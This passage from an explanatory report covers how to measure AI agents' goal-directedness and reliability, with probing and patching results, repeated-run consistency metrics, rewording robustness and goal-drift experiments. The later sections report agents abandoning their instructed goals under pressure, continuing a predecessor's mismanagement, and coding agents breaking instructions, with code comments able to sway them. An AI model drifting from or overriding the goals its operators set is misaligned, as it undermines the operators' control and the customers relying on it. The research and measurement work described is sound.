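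Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activity from after the agent's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activity from before it and 25% for random guessing. Using activity from before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1% of cases, but that is easy to beat because paths through a maze are far from random. A better comparison would be a probe based only on which sequences of moves are common.

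### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's actions. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying internal activity from one run into another. In the maze study, the researchers copied activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, making a different move best. They patched three layers, one at a time, and the agent's move did not change in any of 456 attempts.

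Patching all layers together did change the move. However, replacing everything the model has computed from the map is almost the same as showing it another map, so this result reveals little about how the model represents its goal. The failures at single layers also do not prove that the decoded information is unused, since the other layers still carried the original version.

More targeted interventions can work. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking words for palindromes. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and the researchers searched for heads that carried information about the next task. They then made 250 of these heads take information from the task list in a different prompt. The model wrote code for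 the next task on the other list about 94% of the time, even in another programming language.

This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the representation changed what the model did. But it concerns only the next item on a list in the prompt, and does not show that the model would pursue a goal without such a list. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that blocking 122 of the heads from reading the task hardly affected performance, while blocking 250 reduced it sharply. The model evidently has several routes for the same information, which is another reason not to conclude much from a failed patch.

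### A procedure for a refund agent

A tester can combine these designs to test whether the refund agent is pursuing the goal of following the shop's rules.

1. **Test the parts.** Ask the agent separately to find an order, count the days since delivery and apply the rule to a given number of days. Use the results to calculate how well it should do on complete cases.
2. **Choose what the agent can see.** In one version, put the order record and the rules in the prompt. In another, make the agent look them up. If it does well only in the first version, the problem lies in gathering or remembering information. The maze researchers avoided partly hidden mazes because GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and ran into walls, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking moved towards known dead ends. This made it hard to separate inability from a lack of goal-directedness.
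3. **Choose the reference policy.** When the agent can see everything, compare its decisions with the correct ones under the shop's rules. When it has to discover which option is best, use a reference policy that must also learn. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) compared language model agents with UCB, an algorithm that balances trying uncertain options against using the best one so far. Over 50 rounds, UCB mostly settled on the better of two partners, while the agents often committed to one within a few rounds and sometimes chose the worse.
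4. **Add decoys.** Mark one of two equally good payment methods with a "priority" badge that has no effect. Run the test without the badge, with it on card refunds and with it on bank transfers.
5. **Look inside if possible.** With access to the weights, train a probe for the delivery date, then change the activity it reads and check whether the decision changes. Include changes that should make no difference, such as replacing day 12 with day 15. If the agent is available only through a company's servers, rely on the behavioural tests.

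The runs without the badge matter because the agent may already prefer one method. Suppose it refunds to the card in 70 of 100 runs without the badge, 85 of 100 with the badge on the card, and 55 of 100 with the badge on transfers. The badge shifts the choice by 15 percentage points toward the method it marks. A tester who ran only the version with the badge on the card, and assumed the agent would otherwise choose the card half the time, would estimate the effect at 35 points.

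The tester should also run complete cases in which someone leads the agent through the parts in order, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks. The next table shows four possible results, in correct decisions per 100 cases.

| Expected from the parts | Whole task | Whole task with guidance | GD | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94 | 95 | 0.98 | The agent uses its abilities |
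| 95 | 70 | 94 | 0.44 | It leaves out steps that it can do |
| 95 | 70 | 71 | 0.44 | The parts interfere with each other, or the long context does |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 | It lacks an ability |

The agents in the second and third rows have the same GD score, but only the agent in the second row improves with guidance. That agent may still be unable to identify the steps the task needs. The tester can check by asking it, in separate runs, to list the steps before it starts. If it lists "check the delivery date" and then decides without checking, it identified the step but left it out, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its second round of measurements.

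## Measuring agreement across repeated identical runs

A refund agent that skips the date check in one run may carry it out in the next. A tester can't tell from a single run whether the agent always skips the check or only sometimes does. To find out, the tester has to repeat the task under identical conditions and compare the runs.

### Setting up the runs

The tester holds constant everything the reference frame keeps the same between runs, such as the model version, prompt, tools and memory, then runs each task n times, restoring the environment's starting state before every run. If the €40 refund from one run stayed in the shop's database, the agent should refuse the refund in the next run, and two correct decisions would look like a disagreement. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, adds that if earlier runs alter a shared database, later runs are not independent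 of them, so formulas that assume independence no longer apply.

The tester also has to choose what to compare:

- the outcome, such as a refund or a refusal
- the tools that the agent chose
- the order in which it used them
- the arguments, which are the values it gave to each tool, such as an order number or an amount
- the resources it used, such as tokens, time and money.

Two runs can agree on some of these and differ on others, for example by using the same tools in the same order but paying different amounts. The outcome is mainly what affects a customer, but an auditor who checks cases against a standard procedure may also need the order to match.

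### What still varies

The runs can still differ after all of this is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation by where they enter an agent. The table applies its main categories to the refund agent.

| Where variation enters | Example | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The sampler draws "refuse" instead of "refund" | Fix the seed, if the server accepts one |
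| Numerical computation | Server load slightly changes the token probabilities | Run the model on one's own servers with suitable software |
| Context | The scaffold retrieves a different note about the customer | Save the complete prompt and replay it |
| Scaffold | A slow reply triggers a second attempt | Fix the software version and time limits |
| Environment | Someone edits the order record between runs | Use a copy of the database or recorded replies |

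Lowering the temperature reduces variation from sampling, but by different amounts for different models. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 20 questions. At temperature 0.7, the models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of actions per question. At zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced only one, GPT-5 averaged 1.4, and Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3. Accuracy hardly changed. A tester should also check that the settings have an effect. At temperature 0.7, Gemini at first gave the same actions in over 99% of runs, and its actions varied only after Mehta changed a second setting, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens.

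Batching can change outputs even at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The size of a server's batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which shifts the token scores slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature zero these shifts matter only when the two highest scores are almost equal. When they do change a token, everything after it can change too.

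As with the random number σ, whether the server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. The same set of requests always gives the same outputs, but a single customer can't see or control the other requests.

Engineers can remove the effect with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B this way, but the server processed about 61.5% less text in the same time.

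*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these numerical shifts change the token probabilities, so they may also matter at temperatures above zero. If, for example, they altered one sampled token in 10,000 even with a fixed seed, two runs of 2,000 tokens would diverge about 18% of the time.

A live environment adds variation that fixing the seed cannot remove, because a web page may change or a database may fail to answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same reply to the same call. This isolates the model's own variation, but it may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Which causes of variation to control depends on the question. A shop that wants to know how often customers with identical cases receive different decisions should leave its sampler and servers as they normally are.

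### Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning

It would be cheaper to run the agent once and read the probability that the model gives to each action. This works if the agent acts immediately. If it first writes out its reasoning, the probability just before the action describes only what the model will do after that particular reasoning. The probability of action a after history h is an average over all the chains of reasoning c that the model might have written:

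P(a | h) = Σ_c P(c | h) P(a | h, c)

Suppose the refund agent concludes in 70% of its reasoning chains that the order qualifies, and then pays with probability 0.99. In the other 30%, it concludes that the order does not qualify, and then pays with probability 0.01. The overall probability of a refund is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, so about 58% of pairs of runs will agree. A tester who reads the token probabilities from one run will see 0.99 or 0.01, and will expect 98% to agree.

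Most of the randomness takes effect before the agent states its decision, so the tester has to sample complete runs, including the reasoning, and count the actions. Researchers did this when they tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes.

### The chance that every run succeeds

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several candidate solutions and keep one that works, but pass^k is better for a shop that handles thousands of refunds, because the shop cannot discard the wrong ones.

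If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle request correctly in 6 of 8 runs:

- For k = 1, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75.
- For k = 2, it is 15/28, or about 0.54.
- For k = 4, it is 15/70, or about 0.21.
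- For k = 8, it is 0, because the only group of eight runs contains two failures.

Raising the measured success rate to the fourth power gives a higher figure for k = 4 (0.75⁴ = 0.32). This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. If the agent's true success rate is 0.75, pass^4 is 0.32, but the fourth power of the rate measured over eight runs averages 0.39, because lucky batches raise the figure by more than unlucky ones lower it. The formula with combinations does not have this bias.

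The estimate for a single task is still very noisy. With 7 successes instead of 6, pass^4 would be 0.50, and with 5 it would be 0.07. Averaging over many tasks makes the result more stable.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose one agent solves the same three quarters of its tasks on every run and fails the rest, while another solves each task in three quarters of its runs.

| Measure | Always solves the same 75% of tasks | Solves every task 75% of the time |
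|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| pass^8 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

A benchmark that reports only the average success rate gives both agents the same score, but the shop would have to treat them differently. If the first agent fails only on damaged goods, the shop can send those cases to an employee and trust the agent with the rest. The second agent can fail on any case, but if someone can easily check its answers, running it again will nearly always produce a correct one.

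Real agents fall between these extremes. In the retail part of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02) if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. These figures also reflect changes in the simulated customer's wording, because Yao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the agent but to 1 for the customer.

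Researchers still use the measure with newer versions of the benchmark. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass^1 to separate consistency from ability. The ratio is 1 for the agent that always solves the same tasks and 0.56 for the one that solves every task 75% of the time.

### Measuring outcomes, paths and costs

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in outcomes, trajectories and resources. For outcomes, they run each of T tasks several times, record the share of successes p̂ for each task, and calculate

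C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. For example, an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

For an agent that approves with probability p, the score (2p − 1)² equals twice the share of pairs that agree, minus 1, so the refund agent whose pairs agree 58% of the time scores 0.16. The formula somewhat overstates consistency with few runs. An agent that tosses a coin should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because five tosses never split evenly.

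Trajectory consistency has two parts. The distributional part uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and subtracts the average divergence from 1. The sequential part compares the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divides this by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the average from 1.

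Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, looks up the customer, pays and replies. In another run, it looks up the customer before the order. The two runs contain the same actions, so their distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four actions, so their sequential consistency is 0.5.

For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation σ across runs by the mean μ. They average these ratios over the resources and calculate

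C_res = exp(−average of σ/μ)

If cost is the only resource, and it averages €0.10 per run with a standard deviation of €0.05, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly is marked as failing every run, so such errors distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy.

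Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with faults and changed wording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Agents were much better at choosing the same types of action than at taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

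Outcome consistency makes sense only alongside accuracy, because it can fall as an agent improves. An agent that goes from solving each task 10% of the time to solving each 50% of the time is better, but its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues note a related effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

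The study also does not isolate numerical variation. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to rule out sampling as a cause of differences, but they ran reasoning models at the suppliers' defaults because users cannot set the temperature of those models. For the other models, temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

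### Same tools, different arguments

Yagubyan compared the tools that agents call with the arguments they supply. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 records. In one task, the agent had to find a contact's email address and send her a message.

Tool-sequence similarity uses the same edit distance as sequential consistency. Argument consistency compares calls at the same step of two runs and divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both calls. The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, but the final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

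Vague instructions, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. The choice of model affected arguments less, but Llama 3.3 70B was clearly less consistent than the other models in its choice of tools, with a similarity of 0.71.

Yagubyan also scored every run for correctness. Combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, and the rest 61.2% of the time. Part of this link follows from the scoring rules, which count a run as wrong if it omits a required tool, so an agent that sometimes omits one will have both less similar sequences and more errors.

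Argument consistency did not significantly predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. This conclusion is too strong for an agent that moves money. Suppose a refund call contains an order number, an amount, a payment method and a note. If only the note differs between two runs, the calls score 0.6 because they share three of five distinct values. They get the same score if only the amount differs, even if one run refunds €40 and the other €400. A shop should therefore compare the amount and the order number separately and ignore the wording of the note.

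Yagubyan also found that when two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took an average of only three tool calls, so there were few later steps at which the runs could diverge.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

If an agent behaves differently across identical runs, it may be uncertain about what to do. Mehta tested whether this inconsistency could be used to warn users of mistakes, using 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents could search for a document, read it or give an answer.

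On questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% where it used four or more.

Hard questions could cause both the disagreement and the errors. Mehta therefore measured difficulty by how often all four models answered a question correctly, and checked whether the two were still linked among equally difficult questions. The link weakened but remained significant for GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. It disappeared for Claude, perhaps because Claude was so often both consistent and right that there was little variation to explain.

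Disagreement still predicted wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Mehta measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Across the three models in this comparison, disagreement scored 65% to 74% and stated confidence scored 48% to 55%.

A shop could use this signal by running the refund agent three times and following the majority, or by acting only when all three runs agree and sending the other cases to an employee. In Mehta's data, majority voting raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because an early wrong step often led most of the runs to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. It raised Gemini's accuracy by only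 about 1 point.

Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between models. Mehta simulated 10,000 evaluations by drawing one of the ten runs for each question and model. In 29.3% of them, the four models ranked differently than they did across all the runs. Claude and GPT-5 were only 1.9 points apart, and Llama and Gemini 1.5, so small random differences could reverse the order of either pair. Models with very different scores would rarely change places.

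### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because longer tasks are generally harder.

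The 80% horizon is an imperfect measure of reliability because the success rate behind it mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs. Suppose two hypothetical models both have a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. One model always solves the same 80% of 15-minute tasks and never solves the others. The other has an 80% chance of solving each 15-minute task on any run. On these tasks, pass^8 is 0.80 for the first model and 0.17 for the second.

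Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two sources of variation. If p is the success rate on a particular task and p̄ is the average over tasks, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right is variation between runs of the same task, and the second is variation between tasks. Suppose a model solves half of a set of one-hour tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25, of which variation between runs contributes 0.09 and variation between tasks contributes 0.16. Whether the model fails then depends mostly on which task it gets, and a user who could recognise the easier tasks could get much better results than the average suggests.

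Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, as can questions of the same kind. In Mehta's set, the four models together were right at least 80% of the time on 132 questions and less than 40% of the time on 36. A model that gave the same result every time it attempted a given task would therefore still have a gap between its 50% and 80% horizons if a larger share of the longer tasks were beyond its ability, so the gap does not show that a model is erratic.

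### Mistakes in measuring agreement

A handful of runs is often too few to measure consistency. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 29 runs, or 299 if the agent fails only 1% of the time. Mehta gives a general bound for the share of runs that produce the most common answer. With 95% confidence, the measured share is within 0.78 of the true share after three runs, which is too wide a margin to be of much use, 0.43 after ten and 0.30 after twenty. The bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true share is. A tester who wants only an average for a whole benchmark can use fewer runs per task, but a shop that wants to know how consistently an agent handles one kind of refund needs many runs of that kind.

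**Penalising equally good paths.** *T1-Bench* (2026) counts a conversation as a success only if the agent makes every tool call in a reference solution, with the same parameters, and gets the same outputs. If the reference solution finds the kettle order by its number, an agent that finds it by email address and pays the right amount would fail. *τ-bench* avoids this problem by scoring only the end result. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can then pass even if it breaks the store's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. A tester can avoid both problems by checking every run for the steps that the rules require and letting the rest of the path vary. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful.

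A model that repeats the same mistake can look reliable. Mehta found that on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the answer was wrong even though the model took at most two different paths. These cases made up 61% of errors for Claude, the more consistent model, and 25% for Llama. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were actually right but used a slightly different form of a name. The rest were real mistakes that could not be detected from agreement between runs.

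A refund agent that always reads 03/09 as 9 March instead of 3 September will refuse the same customers every time. On those cases, its outcome consistency is 1 and its pass^k is 0 for every k. A tester who recorded only whether the runs agreed would give the agent a perfect score, and more identical runs would not change it.

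## Measuring stability under rewording and over long tasks

A tester can catch a refund agent that always reads 03/09 as 9 March by writing the date as "3 September" and checking whether the decision changes. This tests invariance, since the date format should not matter. Similarly, in a long session, thirty earlier customers should not affect whether the next one gets a refund, but they may if the agent's goal has shifted.

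### Building pairs that should get the same decision

The tester takes a case with a known correct decision and changes one feature at a time, so that any effect can be traced to that feature. The table gives invented examples for the refund agent, along with similar changes that would alter the task.

| Feature | One version | Other version | A change that would alter the task |
|---|---|---|---|
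| Phrasing | "I'd like to return the kettle" | "Can I send the kettle back?" | "Can I swap the kettle?", which asks for an exchange |
| Order of options | Card refund first | Bank transfer first | Reordering a list that the rules rank by preference |
| Customer's name | Anna | Maria | A name that doesn't match the order record |
| Date format | 3 September | 2026-09-03 | 03/09, unless the instructions say that the day comes first |
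| Tool name | issue_refund | pay_back_customer | A name that suggests store credit |

To check that a difference between two versions is irrelevant, the tester can show each version to a separate group of people who know the shop's rules and ask them what the customer wants, which order she means and what the agent should do. If the answers differ between versions, the tester drops the pair. The test also needs some changes that matter, such as moving the delivery from day 12 to day 45, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass every test of invariance.

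Paraphrases that change the task can go unnoticed. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with instructions to preserve all the information. One of their sample questions is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, but a paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

### Subtracting the variation on identical inputs

Suppose that two runs of the refund agent disagree 10% of the time when their inputs are identical and 25% of the time when one input is paraphrased. About 10 of the 25 disagreements in every 100 paraphrased pairs would have happened without the paraphrase, so rewording adds about 15. With 200 independent pairs of each kind, the margin of error on this difference is about 7 percentage points.

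The same 15 points can come from two quite different problems. Let p be the probability of a refund with the original wording and p′ the probability with the paraphrase. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). If we subtract the average disagreement within the two wordings, the result is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2p′(1 − p′)] = (p − p′)²

To calculate this, the tester has to run both the original and the paraphrase more than once. The next table shows why the extra runs are worthwhile.

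| | Every case shifts slightly | Some cases reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the paraphrase | The chance of a refund falls from 95% to 78% | The usual decision reverses in 19% of cases and stays the same in the rest |
| Disagreement between repeats of the original | 10% | 10% |
| Disagreement between original and paraphrase | 25% | 25% |
| Disagreement between repeats of the paraphrase | 34% | 10% |
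| Average of (p − p′)² | 0.03 | 0.15 |

In the first situation, the paraphrase makes the agent more erratic, and a majority vote over several runs would usually restore the original decision. In the second, some customers get the opposite decision almost every time because of how they phrase their requests, and a majority vote would not help them.

*Agent Identity Evals* does not make this subtraction in its consistency score. It presents each scenario in several equivalent phrasings and calculates the share of pairs with compatible outputs. If 25% of the refund agent's pairs disagree, the agent scores 0.75, but perfect invariance to rewording would raise the score only to 0.90, because random variation would still make 10% of pairs disagree.

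### Rewording in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. The paraphrases in their main results imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer keeps this style in later messages.

The 15 models differed more in prompt robustness than in the other kinds of robustness the study measured. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on *τ-bench*, but several lost much more on GAIA, the benchmark of web and file tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding does less damage in a customer-service task, where only a few sequences of tool calls make sense. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run an entirely different search. The newest models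 were generally a little more robust.

To measure environment robustness, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of tools and data without changing their content. For example, they renamed fields, wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM and wrapped a reply in an extra layer of structure. Most models scored close to the maximum. They also coped well when tool calls failed at random, so they handled real technical faults better than superficial changes of wording. But the study tested only a limited set of format changes, and real software updates can be more disruptive.

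An accuracy ratio can miss changes that rewording causes in an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 cases right with either wording, but the paraphrase turns 15 right decisions into wrong ones and 15 wrong ones into right ones. The ratio is 1 even though 30 outcomes changed. A shop that wants to treat customers alike should therefore count changed decisions too. The maximum also biases the score slightly. When rewording has no effect, chance pushes the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the score counts only the shortfalls.

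*ToolRobustBench* (2026) examines which kinds of rewording cause errors in tool-using agents. It separately alters tool names, tool descriptions, the wording of requests and the surrounding context, and distinguishes between choosing the wrong tool and giving the right tool the wrong arguments. Some of its changes to context add a secondary goal, though, and an agent may be right to act differently when a user wants something else as well. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports earlier findings that small edits to tool descriptions can dramatically change which tool a model prefers.

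### The agent's own earlier answers

In a long session, the agent's past decisions become part of its input. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, studied this effect on a small scale with 26 models and a set of student dilemmas in Korean. They fed a model's previous answer back to it and checked whether it reversed its decision. The reversal rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models.

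In the newer models, the average rate fell from 0.385 to 0.069 when the prompt made them separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. Lee and Park stress that they measured the consistency of the decisions, not their quality. Some of the reversals may have corrected mistakes.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language model agents keep a goal when their surroundings favour another. Each agent managed a simulated investment portfolio, buying and selling stocks every simulated quarter. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served this goal and others served a competing goal, such as maximising profit, so the researchers could infer the agent's priorities from its trades without relying on what it said about them.

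News articles about successful rivals and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders pressured the agent towards the competing goal. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. Once the agent began buying the wrong stocks, it received articles praising its new strategy.

The main drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that serve its goal when there is no pressure, and 60% when there is, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative differences count as zero. Arike and colleagues applied this rule to each of 20 pairs of runs before averaging, so random variation alone produces some apparent drift. For example, an agent whose difference was equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1 would have an average score of 0.05.

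The measured drift was often far larger than that. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 quarters. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a human fund manager might also listen to unhappy stakeholders.

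In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until it detected that the fund had reached a certain value, then return to reducing emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for wrong purchases was zero in all 240 runs, and the model only occasionally failed to sell stocks left over from the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling the old stocks than at avoiding buying more of them.

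Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with a single token repeated thousands of times. If distance were the cause, any text of the same length should have had a similar effect, but most drift scores were much lower. In another test they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models tended to continue whatever pattern of behaviour their context contained. The evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

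### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. None of these drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still did.

However, many of them drifted when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal. Most models' results varied considerably between runs, so a single successful takeover would be weak evidence of stability.

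The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most of the models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but the models may also have had different prior preferences about the two goals.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides some evidence for such preferences. Across three models and three pairs of values, agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, so a check at the start of a session could miss them. Comments in the code were enough to apply the pressure, so someone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to override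 the agent's instructions.

### Longer tasks and the spread between runs

In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. Menon and colleagues report that performance on this benchmark differed greatly between models, and that even capable models could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

Rare failures of this kind make an average misleading. Suppose an agent earns €1,000 in each of nine runs and loses €500 in the tenth. Its average profit is €850, which doesn't show the owner how bad a run can be or how often to expect a loss. Testers should report every run, or at least the worst one and the share that end in a loss. They also need to read the logs of failed runs, because an agent that forgets to reorder drinks may still be trying to make money.

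More recent agents can keep a goal for a long time when nothing in the task promotes a different one. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four combinations of model and coding software build browser games from written specifications. Runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest used 2.13 billion tokens. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, according to the development logs, but the best combination scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. Poor results on a long task are therefore not enough to show that an agent's goal has drifted.

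### Comparing separate sessions

Perrier and Bennett, who count persistence across sessions among their conditions for agency, propose a way to measure it in *Agent Identity Evals*. They start the same agent in D sessions and ask it each time who it is and what its current plan or goal is. If F_t is its answer in session t and d is the distance in meaning between two answers, the persistence score is

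P = average over t of max(0, 1 − d(F_t, F_{t+1}) / (d_max + ε))

Here d_max is the largest distance between any two of the answers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by d_max can give an agent whose goal drifts a higher stability score than one whose goal barely changes. Suppose one refund agent's stated goal moves steadily over five sessions from following the rules to closing cases quickly, with a distance of 0.1 between consecutive sessions and 0.4 between the first and the last. Each comparison gives 1 − 0.1/0.4, so the agent scores 0.75. Another agent alternates between two nearly identical descriptions of the same goal, 0.02 apart. Each comparison gives 1 − 0.02/0.02, so it scores about 0. A tester should therefore also report the distances themselves, including the distance from the first answer to the last.

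A separate score measures recovery. The tester disturbs the agent, for example with a misleading prompt, and then corrects it. If the disturbance moves the agent's self-description a distance of 0.5 from the original and one correction reduces that distance to 0.2, the agent has recovered 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 60% of the distance.

Perrier and Bennett's experiments simulate sessions with different amounts of memory. Memory can help an agent keep a goal from an earlier session, but it can also preserve drift. The refund agent starts each morning from the shop's original instructions if its scaffold deletes everything overnight, but if the scaffold saves a note such as "customers are happier when I approve quickly", the previous day's drift may continue. To find out which effect is stronger, the tester can run the same sequence of sessions with the memory intact, with an empty memory, and with notes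 from a different sequence.

An agent's self-description may not reflect how it acts, and it also depends on how the question is asked. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), agents gave a particular identity fact in all 48 answers to direct questions but in only 1 of 48 open-ended self-portraits. When two models graded identical responses, their grades also differed by 12.5 percentage points on average. Arike and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their goals matched their trades fairly well, but the researchers could check this only because they had scored the trades separately.

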